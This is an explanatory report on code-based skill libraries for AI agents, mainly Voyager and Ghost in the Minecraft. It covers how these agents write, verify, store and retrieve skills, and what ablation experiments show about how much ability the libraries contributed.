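# Skill libraries of executable code: what an agent's stored programs contain, and how far they can be inspected and corrected

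## What is a skill library made of code?

A skill library is a collection of procedures that an AI agent can look up and reuse on later tasks. In a library made of code, the procedures are programs. The best-known example belongs to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft (Wang, Xie and colleagues, *VOYAGER*, 2023). Voyager ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which the researchers did not train further. It got better at the game by writing small JavaScript programs and keeping the ones that worked. Developers have since applied the idea to web browsing, office work and software engineering, and much of what agents now store is not code.

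### Agents, weights and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and stops after one answer. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it requests and decides when to stop. The usual shorthand is that an agent is a model plus a harness (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop that runs the model and call the model's instructions and tool descriptions the "scaffold". This report follows the broader usage, in which the harness is everything around the model, including its tools and memory.

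The model's weights are the numbers inside its neural network that training adjusts. They give the agent its general abilities, such as following an instruction, writing JavaScript or knowing that planks come from logs. To change them, developers have the agent run many tasks, score the runs and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. No line in the resulting file stands for planks, so an engineer cannot simply open it and correct that fact. The input that the harness gives a finished model is easier to change because, in Hugging Face's words, "it's just text: change a prompt and redeploy".

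A stored skill is part of the harness, the software around the model. Wang, Xie and colleagues could only send GPT-4 text and read its replies, so anything Voyager kept from its experience had to be stored in files outside the model. Anyone with access to those files can copy, edit or delete them without changing the model's weights. However, Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of "an agent" tests the model and harness together, so a single score does not show which of them produced the result.

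Li's survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more formal definition with four parts, *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*). *C* is a condition that takes the agent's observations and goal, and returns 1 if the skill is relevant and 0 if not. *π* is the procedure, *T* is the rule for stopping, and *R* is the interface through which other skills can call this one.

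A Minecraft program called mineCobblestone, which appears in Voyager's instructions to its models, illustrates these parts. Its procedure looks for a wooden pickaxe in the inventory, crafts one if there is none, explores for up to 60 seconds to find stone and then mines eight blocks. It stops when it has the eight blocks or has failed to get a pickaxe. Its interface is its name, which another program can call. The program doesn't contain the condition for using it. In Voyager, that condition comes from retrieval, in which the harness compares the descriptions of stored skills with the current task to pick which skills to show the model.

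Li also counts adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adds to a model, as skills. They are not part of a skill library in the sense used here. The distinction matters because, as Li's comparison shows, people can audit programs and written instructions by reading them and revise them without retraining, but can do neither with adapters.

### Four forms of stored skill

One of Voyager's skills, craftWoodenPlanks, is a program that holds a list of seven kinds of log and a matching list of seven kinds of plank. It searches the inventory for any of the logs, calls another program to mine one if it finds none, and then crafts four planks of the matching kind. To craft them, it calls craftItem, a control primitive, which is a basic action that people wrote for skills to use. Another primitive, mineBlock, finds blocks of a given type within 32 blocks of the agent and collects them.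 A skill like craftWoodenPlanks therefore makes a few decisions and relies on a good deal of human-written code to carry them out.

The computer executes all of this as written, including any mistakes, and craftWoodenPlanks contains one. If the agent starts with no logs, the program mines one but doesn't check the inventory again. The variable that should name the kind of log is still empty, so the lookup in the list of planks finds nothing and craftItem receives no item. The skill passed Voyager's check before it entered the library, presumably because the agent was already carrying a log. A person who reads JavaScript can find the fault in a minute or two.

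In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a Minecraft agent that stores plans instead of programs. When the agent reaches a goal, it saves the list of actions it took, such as exploring for an object, approaching it and mining it with a certain tool. A language model later condenses several of these lists into one reference plan, which the planning model receives as input the next time a similar goal comes up.

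Agents that work on websites can do the same. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, had a model extract routines, such as "find a place by its name", from successful browsing sessions. Each step of a routine contains a description of the page's state, the reasoning and an action. The model also replaces specific details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product's name. The actions are snippets of code, but the agent reads the routine and then chooses its own next action instead of running the routine.

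*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between a plan in steps and a program with the instruction to move a Coke can a bit to the right. The plan is to pick up the can, move a bit right and place the can, which works only if the robot already has some way to "move a bit right". The program repeats the approach until the can is in the gripper, closes the gripper, reads its position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and opens the gripper again. In the program, "a bit" is a number that somebody can look at and change.

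Some agents store lessons as written advice. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes ExpeL as distilling past attempts into insights that go into the model's prompt for the next attempt. Reflexion keeps verbal reflections between attempts. In Minecraft, Zhu and colleagues' agent has an entry to the effect that mining iron ore with a wooden pickaxe yields nothing, though this comes from a wiki and not from the agent's own play. Advice is a borderline kind of skill, since it can warn against an action without laying out a procedure.

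Most of the skills that companies now distribute are **packages of instructions and scripts**. A skill package is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a package for handling PDF files. When the agent starts, the harness shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill. If the model judges the PDF skill relevant, it reads all of SKILL.md, and it opens another file, forms.md, only when it has a form to fill in. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts every field from a form, and the agent can run it without reading either the script or the PDF.

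A computer executes a program exactly as written, but a model must interpret steps and advice, so the same instructions may lead to different actions on different days or with different models. A script does the same thing to the same PDF each time, but in a game the same mining program can have different results, because whether any stone is within reach depends on where the agent is standing. A package contains both programs and instructions, sometimes in one file. Anthropic notes that a script can serve as a tool or as documentation, and advises authors to make clear whether the model should run it or read it.

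*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* draws the boundary more strictly. It groups Voyager with Agent Workflow Memory, ExpeL and Reflexion, arguing that in all of them the stored item is an input to a language model "that still decides each step". That is too strong for Voyager, because a skill's code determines what happens once it is called, and no model decides anything while mineCobblestone runs. But the criticism is right that a model decides whether to call the skill at all. For each new task, GPT-4 sees the retrieved skills as text and writes a new program, in which it can call, imitate or ignore them.

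### Minecraft as a test bed

Much of the early evidence comes from Minecraft, a game that suits the subject. It has no final goal or storyline. The software generates a new, large three-dimensional landscape for each world, and the player explores it, gathers materials and turns them into other things. Zhu and colleagues counted 262 items that an agent could obtain in the game's main world by gathering and crafting, excluding those that need trading, treasure chests or other special means. Each item has prerequisites, so together the items form a tree.

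Tools are the trunk of that tree. They come in grades of wood, stone, iron and diamond, and a material of one grade generally yields only to a tool of the grade before. To test a fixed order of tasks against Voyager's own choices, Wang, Xie and colleagues wrote out the route to a first diamond in ten steps:

1. mine three logs
2. craft a crafting table
3. craft a wooden pickaxe
4. mine eleven cobblestones
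5. craft a stone pickaxe
6. craft a furnace
7. mine three pieces of iron ore
8. smelt them
9. craft an iron pickaxe
10. mine one diamond.

The agent needs eleven cobblestones, three for a stone pickaxe and eight for a furnace. A diamond pickaxe also takes three diamonds and two sticks. If the agent fails at any step, it gets no further. If a skill library helps at all, it should help here, because an agent that keeps a working procedure for the early steps does not have to invent them again in the next world.

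Minecraft also makes agents built on language models look more capable than they are, for two reasons. First, the internet is full of advice about the game, and Wang, Xie and colleagues remark that even GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, understood its mechanics well enough to make an external wiki optional. Second, Voyager and *Ghost in the Minecraft* use human-written scripts for walking, aiming and digging, rather than working the keyboard and mouse from the picture on the screen as a person does. For this reason, Wang, Xie and colleagues declined to compare Voyager directly with agents that play from pixels.

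### From program learning to skill packages

Libraries of learned programs are older than agents built on large language models. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presented a system that learns to solve small problems by searching for programs. It extends its own programming language by turning fragments shared between solutions into new functions. One of its tasks was to sort a list of numbers, given a few examples of unsorted and sorted lists. After six rounds of learning, a typical solution used five function calls, and the search took less than ten minutes. The same program needs 32 calls in the language DreamCoder started with, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would have taken more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it. The library also made the program easier to read, almost like English: take the largest number, then the second largest, and so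 on. Besides building the library, DreamCoder trained a neural network to guide the search.

*Code as Policies* replaced the search with a language model that wrote the programs directly. Liang and colleagues showed the model a few instructions with matching robot code, and it then wrote Python for new instructions without further training. When a program called a function that did not exist, the model wrote that function too, and later programs could reuse it. Because the output was code, ordinary software could screen it. Before the robot moved, the system checked that the program contained no import statements and no calls to Python's commands for running arbitrary code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, says this work gave definite form to the approach of using model-written programs as robot policies.

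Voyager combined the two lines of work. GPT-4 wrote the programs, a second instance of GPT-4 judged whether each had done its job, and the harness stored the successful ones for retrieval. Research on the idea then grew quickly. Li's survey, which runs to the end of May 2026, includes two papers from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from 2026, for a total of 124. Li's selection rules left no papers from 2024, although *Agent Workflow Memory* appeared that year, so the counts are more reliable evidence of the recent growth than of the earlier gap.

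Skill packages brought the idea into commercial products. Voyager wrote its own library, whereas Anthropic presented its format in 2025 mainly as a way for people and organisations to give an agent their know-how, and only hoped that agents would in time create and edit skills themselves. That has begun to happen. Ding and colleagues describe an Anthropic tool that generates a complete skill folder, including test cases, from a short description. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18, 2025. Willison (2025), in a post on *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

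In August 2026 a group of companies that included Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS published another standard, Agent Plugins 1.0. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), the standard bundles skills and connections to outside tools into plugins that developers can install in many agents. An agent may now use a skill that neither it nor the person running it helped to make. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources, and reading every file in the skill's folder when the source is less certain.

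### Ability, inspection and growth

An agent's ability comes partly from its skill library and partly from its other components. When Voyager crafts an iron pickaxe, GPT-4 supplies the recipe, the control primitives do the digging, and the library supplies the rest. Researchers usually separate these contributions with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures how much performance drops.

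Agent Skills' *what are skills*, on the format's own site, says that anyone can read a SKILL.md file and understand what it does, which makes skills "easy to audit and improve". The fault in craftWoodenPlanks partly supports this, since a reader can find it just by reading the code. But the file shows only what the skill will do if called, and the model's weights still determine whether the agent calls it.

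An agent can gain a skill by adding a program to its library, or its developers can train the skill into its weights by reinforcement learning, imitation or fine-tuning, together called gradient-based skill learning. Zhu and colleagues argue that knowledge in text is explicit and carries over directly to similar tasks, while the Minecraft agents trained by reinforcement learning had their one goal, getting a diamond, fixed in their weights. A fair comparison has to include what each side starts with, and the agents that store text start with a language model already trained at great expense and with actions that people wrote by hand.

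## How does an agent write, test, store and retrieve a skill?

Voyager starts with an empty skill library and fills it while it plays. GPT-4 chooses the tasks, writes the programs and judges them. GPT-3.5, which cost a fifteenth as much at the time, writes descriptions of the programs. The rest is ordinary software, which runs each program in the game, collects the resulting messages and uses the descriptions to find stored programs.

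### Voyager's loop

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues published comes down to this:

```
repeat:
    task = GPT-4 proposes a task, given the agent's state and its record
    for round 1 to 4:
        skills  = the 5 stored programs that best match the task
                  and the latest game messages
        program = GPT-4 writes JavaScript, given the task, the skills,
                  the last attempt, its errors and messages, and the critique
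        run the program in the game; note messages, errors, new state
        success, critique = a second GPT-4 call judges the new state
        if success: leave the inner loop
    if success: store the program, list the task as completed
    otherwise:  list the task as failed
```

Wang and colleagues call the first step the automatic curriculum. GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, its surroundings, the tasks it has completed or failed, and the overall aim of discovering "as many diverse things as possible". It returns one short task, such as mining a certain number of blocks. The instructions rule out building, placing, planting and trading, because confirming the result would require looking at the screen, and GPT-4 at the time accepted only text. The checking method therefore limits what the library can contain before GPT-4 writes any code.

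GPT-4 occasionally proposed impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. The four-round limit keeps the agent from working on such a task forever. A task that fails for some other reason can come up again later, when the agent may have better tools or more skills.

The harness builds a new prompt each round instead of continuing a conversation, and includes the information GPT-4 needs about the previous attempt. It also repeats the retrieval, so if a game message in round one mentions missing planks, the harness can add a plank-making skill to the prompt for round two.

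### What GPT-4 has to work with

GPT-4 does not write code to move the agent's legs. Wang and colleagues supplied these control primitives:

- exploreUntil walks in a given direction until some condition holds or the time runs out, by default after 60 seconds.
- mineBlock finds and collects blocks of a named type.
- craftItem makes an item at a crafting table.
- placeItem puts a block at a given position.
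- smeltItem heats an item in a furnace with a chosen fuel.
- killMob attacks a creature and collects what it drops.
- getItemFromChest, depositItemIntoChest and checkItemInsideChest handle storage.

A single primitive can carry out several steps. craftItem, for example, finds a crafting table within 32 blocks, walks to it, looks up the recipe and makes the item. The code GPT-4 writes only has to ensure that a table is already there. For anything the primitives don't cover, GPT-4 can use functions from Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling Minecraft characters, such as those for finding a path, equipping a tool, eating, fishing and sleeping. The prompt includes the source code of most of the primitives, which gives GPT-4 examples of how to use Mineflayer as well as functions to call.

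The prompt also contains rules for writing skills. Wang and colleagues tell GPT-4 that its function "will be reused for building more complex functions", so it should be "generic and reusable". The function should check the inventory for the items it needs and collect any that are missing, and its name should describe the task. GPT-4 may not write infinite loops or functions that call themselves, and it may not search for blocks more than 32 blocks away, which would amount to seeing through walls.

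Functions are meant to be generic, but each must take the agent as its only argument, so a later program cannot pass it a quantity. For example, mineCobblestone always mines eight blocks, so an agent that needs eleven has to call it twice, call mineBlock directly or write another function. This is why several of the skills Wang and colleagues published have a number in their names, such as smeltFiveRawIron and catchFiveFishSafely.

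### From a failed attempt to a working program

After each run, GPT-4 receives up to three kinds of feedback: JavaScript errors if the code cannot run, messages that the primitives and the new program write to the game's chat, and advice from the second GPT-4 call, known as the critic, if its output marks the task as failed.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 wrote a function called craftAcaciaAxe, for an item that doesn't exist in Minecraft. The game has acacia logs and acacia planks, but an axe made from any kind of wood is simply a wooden axe. When the program tried to craft the item, it stopped with the error "No item named acacia axe" and the number of the line at fault. In the next round, GPT-4 renamed the function craftWoodenAxe and had it craft a wooden axe from the same acacia planks.

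When materials are missing, the game sends a chat message instead. While the agent was trying to make a stone shovel, the game reported that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks. GPT-4 then added steps to the program to check for planks and get more if necessary. In both examples the feedback is specific about the problem, which is probably why a model that cannot see the game can fix its code within a few rounds.

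A program can also run without an error and achieve nothing. If mineCobblestone fails to get a pickaxe, it reports this in the chat and finishes normally. Wang and colleagues adapted AutoGPT, an agent, for comparison, and their version would have counted this as success because it treated a step as complete once its code ran without an error. In Voyager, the critic decides whether the program succeeded. This check, called self-verification, is the only test a program must pass to enter the library.

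The harness stores only the version that passed, so a person who later opens craftWoodenAxe won't see that its first version tried to craft an item that does not exist.

### How the library finds a skill again

When a program passes, GPT-3.5 reads the code and describes it in at most six sentences, without using the function's name. Wang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-3.5 include a worked example, a description of mineCobblestone that covers the main steps but leaves out the 60-second limit on exploring. Such a description is good enough to find the program, but a reader needs the code to learn what the program does when there is no stone nearby.

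The harness then turns the description into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The library stores each program as a value whose key is the embedding of its description.

The agent retrieves skills by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers. For a new task, GPT-3.5 first writes a suggestion for how to do it. The harness adds any messages from the game, computes an embedding of the combined text and picks the five stored descriptions whose embeddings are closest to it. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses invented embeddings with three numbers each. Suppose the text for the task "mine cobblestone for a furnace" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0).

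| Stored skill | Invented embedding | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
| mineCobblestone | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
| mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0 | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.80 |
| craftWoodenPickaxe | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| catchFiveFishSafely | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 |

The similarity is calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. For mineCobblestone that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. (Every list here has length 1 as a vector. Otherwise the sum would also have to be divided by the two lengths.) If the harness retrieved two skills, GPT-4 would receive the two mining programs but not craftWoodenPickaxe, although the agent needs a pickaxe to mine anything made of stone. This can happen because embeddings measure whether two descriptions are about similar things, and a prerequisite may be about something quite different.

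Wang and colleagues tested retrieval on 309 samples. The right skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the first five 96.5% of the time, which supports showing GPT-4 five skills instead of one. They don't explain how they determined the right skill. The test also doesn't measure whether GPT-4 used the skill once it was in the prompt.

### How one skill calls another

In outline, and in plain words instead of JavaScript, mineCobblestone looks like this:

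```
mineCobblestone:
    if there is no wooden pickaxe in the inventory:
        craftWoodenPickaxe              (another skill)
        look in the inventory again
    if there is a wooden pickaxe:
        hold it
        exploreUntil stone is in range  (primitive, 60 seconds at most)
        mineBlock: stone, 8             (primitive)
    otherwise:
        report the failure in the chat
```

The line craftWoodenPickaxe is an ordinary function call. The computer runs that program and then returns to the next line of mineCobblestone. mineCobblestone doesn't contain the steps for making a pickaxe, and GPT-4 did not have to write them again. A later skill for making a furnace could call mineCobblestone in the same way and get the pickaxe-making along with it.

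For this to work, craftWoodenPickaxe has to be available when the program runs, whether or not retrieval found it. Commonplace, a project that keeps agents' notes in text files, reviewed the code released by Wang and colleagues in June 2026 and found that Voyager's harness puts five skills in the prompt but sends every program in the library to the game. A retrieved skill can therefore call one that was not in GPT-4's prompt for that round. This saves space in the prompt, but it also means that the prompt doesn't show all the code that might run.

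The Commonplace review also found that, because the library identifies programs by name, a new function from GPT-4 replaces any old one with the same name in the live library. A copy of the old file stays on disk. Every skill that calls that name will then run the new code, even though the skill itself hasn't changed and nobody has checked that it still works.

People can also use a finished library in another world, and the setup guide that Wang and colleagues published with the code explains how. The user loads the library's folder and gives Voyager a new task, such as crafting a diamond pickaxe. The software splits the task into smaller goals and works through them with the stored skills. A good library doesn't help much if the agent pursues these goals in the wrong order, and the guide warns that the split is sometimes illogical. If it is, the user can run that step again.

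### Ghost in the Minecraft: plans instead of programs

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (GITM), by Zhu and colleagues, divides the work differently. It uses GPT-3.5 throughout, in two main roles, above a layer of hand-written scripts.

In the first role, GPT-3.5 breaks a goal into smaller ones. Every goal is to obtain a certain number of some item, given certain materials and a tool. For a wooden pickaxe, the materials are three planks and two sticks, and the tool is a crafting table. Each of those becomes a goal with its own materials and tools, until the system reaches things that need nothing else, such as logs. The facts come from the recipes and a Minecraft wiki. The harness then works through the tree of goals from the bottom up, so that the agent has the planks before it tries to make the pickaxe.

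In the second role, GPT-3.5 plans how to reach one of these smaller goals. It writes a list of structured actions, each with a name and a few details, such as which object to mine and which tool to use. To choose the set of possible actions, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 break 3,141 existing Minecraft tasks into steps, then kept the common steps and merged similar ones. The resulting actions are equip, explore, approach, mine or attack, dig down, go up, build, craft or smelt, and apply a tool to something.

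People wrote the script behind each action. The explore script divides the landscape into squares of 20 by 20 blocks and moves the agent through them in a fixed order until it finds the object, digging a tunnel when underground. The script stops after 10,000 steps. The approach script uses a standard path-finding algorithm and can place a block under the agent's feet when it needs to climb. GPT-3.5 therefore never writes code that controls movement, and Zhu and colleagues instruct it, "You cannot define any new function".

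The harness carries out the list one action at a time. After each action, the script returns whether the action succeeded and what changed in the inventory. If an action fails, the harness stops, gives GPT-3.5 the reason and has it plan again from that point. Voyager instead runs a whole program before the critic judges anything.

GITM's memory is a dictionary that maps each sub-goal to a list of action sequences that have achieved it. The first time a sub-goal comes up, GPT-3.5 plans without help. After the first success, it receives the saved sequence as a reference, and the harness adds each new successful sequence to the list. When the list reaches five, GPT-3.5 merges the sequences into one plan that replaces them. Zhu and colleagues instruct it to include every necessary step, even if some runs skipped one through luck, and to leave out steps that only dealt with an accident. The merged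 plan goes into memory untested, though the agent tries a version of it whenever the sub-goal comes up again.

For cobblestone, such a plan might be to explore for stone, approach it, and mine it with a wooden pickaxe. This is shorter than mineCobblestone and easier for a non-programmer to read. But it has no equivalent of the call to craftWoodenPickaxe, because one stored plan cannot call another. The need for a pickaxe appears instead in the tree of goals, which the system builds separately. An engineer who wanted to know everything that happens when the agent sets out to get cobblestone would have to look in several places, not just the stored plan.

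The plan has no "if" statements either. When the inventory has no pickaxe, the code stored in mineCobblestone determines what happens next. In GITM, the mining action fails and GPT-3.5 chooses the next step. Merging increases this difference because it removes the steps that dealt with unusual situations. The model can respond to unforeseen problems, for which a program would have no branch, but a reader of the plan can't tell what the agent will do when something goes wrong.

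mineCobblestone needs no language model once it is running, but GITM never runs its stored plans directly. A computer could carry out a GITM plan, because each step names a script and its details. Instead, the harness gives the plan to GPT-3.5 as an example, and the model writes a new list of steps each time. A version without the model would stop at the first failed action. The conditional decisions in GITM therefore come from either GPT-3.5 or the hand-written scripts, and the memory mainly saves the planner from working out a familiar sequence again.

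### What the success check can miss

GITM's goals are easy to check because each one is to obtain some number of an item, and the game reports the inventory after every action. Voyager's tasks are more varied, with fighting and eating as well as gathering, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge instead of writing a test for each task. In their ablations, GPT-4's judgments mattered more to the agent's progress than any other kind of feedback.

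The critic receives the task, advice from GPT-3.5 about the task, and the agent's state after the run. That state includes the inventory, equipment, health, hunger, position, nearby blocks and known chests. The critic does not receive the program, the chat messages or the inventory from before the run.

Leaving out the chat messages is sensible because they can be wrong. The mineCobblestone program, for example, ignores the result of its search. Even if the 60 seconds ran out, it reports in the chat that it has found stone and then that it has mined eight blocks. A critic that relied on the chat might be misled by these messages, but counting the cobblestones in the inventory avoids this error.

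The lack of information about the agent's state before the program ran is a bigger problem. If the agent already has eight cobblestones, a program that does nothing can pass the test for mining eight. The examples that Wang and colleagues give the critic have the same weakness. Rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent killed a zombie, but it could come from an earlier fight. A full hunger bar counts as proof that the agent ate, but the agent may not have been hungry. The curriculum reduces the risk by favouring new tasks, for which the agent usually doesn't have the item yet, but it can still repeat a task when the agent needs more of some material.

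Voyager uses the critic's verdict to decide both whether to move on to another task and whether to store the program. The verdict suits the first decision better, because moving on only requires that the task is done. An agent with eight cobblestones can make a furnace however it got them. A program should be stored only if it works, which a completed task doesn't guarantee. A program that collects the right items and then walks the agent into lava could still pass, because the harness revives the agent with its inventory intact.

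Even a correct verdict covers only one run. The instruction to check for missing items adds many branches to the programs, and a single run follows one path through them. If the agent is already carrying a wooden pickaxe, the run doesn't test whether mineCobblestone can get one. The fault in craftWoodenPlanks, which appears only when the agent has no logs, probably went undetected for this reason. Running each new program again from an empty inventory would catch some of these faults but take more time in the game.

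The critic also makes mistakes about information it does receive. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. GPT-4 then rewrites a program that already worked, and after four rounds the harness may discard it. If the critic instead accepts a program that failed, the program enters the library, where later programs can call it.

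*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) provides a little evidence on how often that second kind happens. It extended Voyager to building tasks by giving a newer model, GPT-4o, screenshots of the game. The agent attempted five structures ten times each, and Smyth and Suglia checked the critic's verdicts by hand. The critic passed 20 of the 50 attempts, and 18 of those were real successes. Both false passes were pyramids, which required three platforms of different sizes, each centred on the one below. Two errors in 20 passes are too few to give a reliable rate, and judging a pyramid from a screenshot is harder than counting logs. For simple gathering tasks, I expect wrong verdicts to be rarer than untested branches.

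According to the Commonplace review, Voyager stores a skill's code and description but no test, no list of the conditions the skill needs and no record of the run that got it accepted. A person who doubts a skill can read it, but to retest it they have to work out what the agent should be carrying and where it should stand.

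## How much of the Minecraft agents' ability was in their libraries?

The libraries contributed less to the agents' ability than Voyager's reputation suggests. In the 2023 experiments, Voyager without its library could still do nearly everything the full agent did, though it usually needed more attempts. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (GITM) gained more from its memory, which stores plans rather than programs. Both agents also depended on what their language models already knew and on a good deal of human-written software.

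### Three stores of ability

A Minecraft agent's ability can come from three sources. The model's weights hold prior knowledge, such as how to write JavaScript and what a furnace is for. Programmers wrote the control primitives and the game interface. The learned library holds what the agent has added by playing, and removing it leaves the other two sources in place.

Voyager has the same fact in more than one place. GPT-4 can supply the fact that sticks are made from planks, and a stored skill for making sticks contains it too. So does Voyager's interface, which looks up recipes in the game's data and reports which materials are missing. If researchers delete the skill, the agent can recover the recipe from GPT-4 or the game, so a small drop in performance means that the skill was replaceable, though the agent may still have been using it.

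The human-written part is also larger than a list of primitives suggests. Wang and colleagues added checks and error handling to the functions beneath Voyager's skills so that one failed step would not halt a program, and their harness picks up the agent's crafting table and furnace after each run. Zhu and colleagues set their agent's block-breaking speed and strength to 100, mainly following an earlier Minecraft agent. They also gave it simulated laser range-finding and a map of the nearby blocks instead of the picture on the screen. Neither team measured how much these additions contributed.

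### Voyager with and without its library

Wang and colleagues ran each version of the agent three times, for up to 160 rounds of writing, running and judging a program. The table gives the average number of rounds before the agent made its first tool of each grade.

| First tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
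| Diamond | none in 3 runs | none in 3 runs | 102 (1 run of 3) |

The library could hardly have helped with the wooden tool, since it held only a few programs by round six. At the stone level, the agent without a library was slightly faster. At the iron level, the agent with the library was eight rounds faster, but three runs are too few to be sure the library helped. The paper reports a spread of ±7 rounds with the library and ±11 without it. If those are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is √(7²/3 + 11²/3), or about 7.5 rounds, which is nearly as large as the difference.

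The diamond result is weaker still. If one of the six runs was going to reach a diamond tool with or without a library, it had a 50% chance of being in the group with the library.

Wang and colleagues' best-known result is that Voyager made a wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, taking an average of 6 rounds against AutoGPT's 92. Without its library, Voyager took 7 rounds, which is still about 13 times faster. At the stone level, Voyager was 10.4 times faster than AutoGPT without the library and 8.5 times faster with it. At the iron level, it was 4.7 times faster without the library and 6.4 times faster with it. The 15.3 figure is therefore a result about the rest of Voyager's harness. It is also imprecise, because AutoGPT's average has a spread of ±72 rounds.

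A comparison with Reflexion suggests that the automatic curriculum mattered more than the skill library early on. Wang and colleagues adapted Reflexion to Minecraft and gave it messages from the game, error reports and Voyager's self-verification. By their list of features, it lacked only the skill library and the curriculum. In three runs of 160 rounds it never made a wooden tool, and one run ended with two kinds of log, some dirt, some sand and some wheat seeds. Voyager with the curriculum but no library made a wooden tool in seven rounds. Reflexion was told to explore the world and get as many items as possible, which seems not to have been specific enough. The curriculum uses GPT-4's knowledge of the game to propose specific tasks. When Voyager instead picked its tasks at random from a list of 101 items, it discovered 93% fewer items.

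Removing self-verification cut the number of items by 73%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents for the physical world, takes this as a sign that the acceptance test affects what an agent learns to reuse. That may well be true, but Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the critic's other role, deciding when to move on. The experiment removed both roles together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from worse programs in the library.

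The tool tree may also understate the library's value, because the agent keeps some of its progress in its inventory, which lasts for the whole run. An agent that is carrying a stone pickaxe doesn't need to know how it made one.

The library seems to matter more over a longer run. The full agent discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds, whereas the agent without a library showed "a tendency to plateau in the later stages". Wang and colleagues' explanation is that new skills build on older ones. This is plausible, since an agent without a library has only four rounds to get every step of a late task right.

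### A new world with an empty inventory

Wang and colleagues also tested the library after emptying the agent's inventory, so that items it had already collected could not help. They put the agent in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not seen before, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 rounds. The table shows the average number of rounds, and the number of successes where an agent failed at least once.

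| Task | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 39 (1 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 19 |
| Golden sword | 30 (1 of 3) | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket | none | 27 | 21 |
| Compass | 30 (2 of 3) | 26 | 18 |

The agent succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. Averaged over the four tasks, it needed 19 rounds with the library and about 30 without, or roughly a third fewer. It needed fewer rounds with the library on every task, and the difference for the compass is clear even with three attempts on each side (18 ± 2 rounds against 26 ± 3). These results are better evidence for the library than the tool tree is, but they show mainly that the library made the agent faster, since GPT-4 could nearly always work out the missing programs again within the limit.

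The tasks were new to Voyager, but it had made similar items during the exploration runs, such as a diamond sword, a clock and a bucket of water. The results show that stored programs carry over to a new landscape and to similar items, but they don't show how useful the library is for an unfamiliar kind of task.

AutoGPT's results are the most direct sign that some of the ability was in the library files. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four of 12 with a copy of Voyager's library. If the library made no difference, there would be only about a 5% chance that all four successes came from the attempts that used it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* concludes that a library "can outlive the agent that built it", and Wang and colleagues describe Voyager's as a "plug-and-play asset".

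AutoGPT with the library still did much worse than Voyager without it, with 4 successes to Voyager's 11. The curriculum can't explain that gap, since GPT-4 split the task into smaller goals for both agents. The main remaining difference on Wang and colleagues' list is self-verification. AutoGPT didn't check whether its programs had worked, so it could leave a goal unfinished and then fail at everything that depended on it, which limited how much even a library of good programs could help.

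### Changing the model instead

Wang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing programs, while GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results. The agent obtained 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote the programs. If that ratio applies to the full agent's 63 items, the version with GPT-3.5 obtained about 11.

Part of this gap may be due to the library, because a model that writes few working programs also stores few and has less to build on later. The contributions of the model and the library therefore can't simply be added together. A strong model fills the library faster, and on these tasks it also seems to need the library less.

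In 2025, Smyth and Suglia reran Voyager with the newer model GPT-4o and kept the skill library. Without screenshots, the agent took 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe, 19 for a stone one and 25 for an iron one, and it made the iron pickaxe within the 30-round limit in two of three runs. The original Voyager took 6, 11 and 21 rounds. For wooden and stone tools, changing the model made more difference than removing the library had in 2023. GPT-4o was not a worse programmer in general, and Smyth and Suglia suspect that the prompts suited GPT-4 better. Three runs are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that the score may also depend partly on prompts written by people.

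### Memory in *Ghost in the Minecraft*

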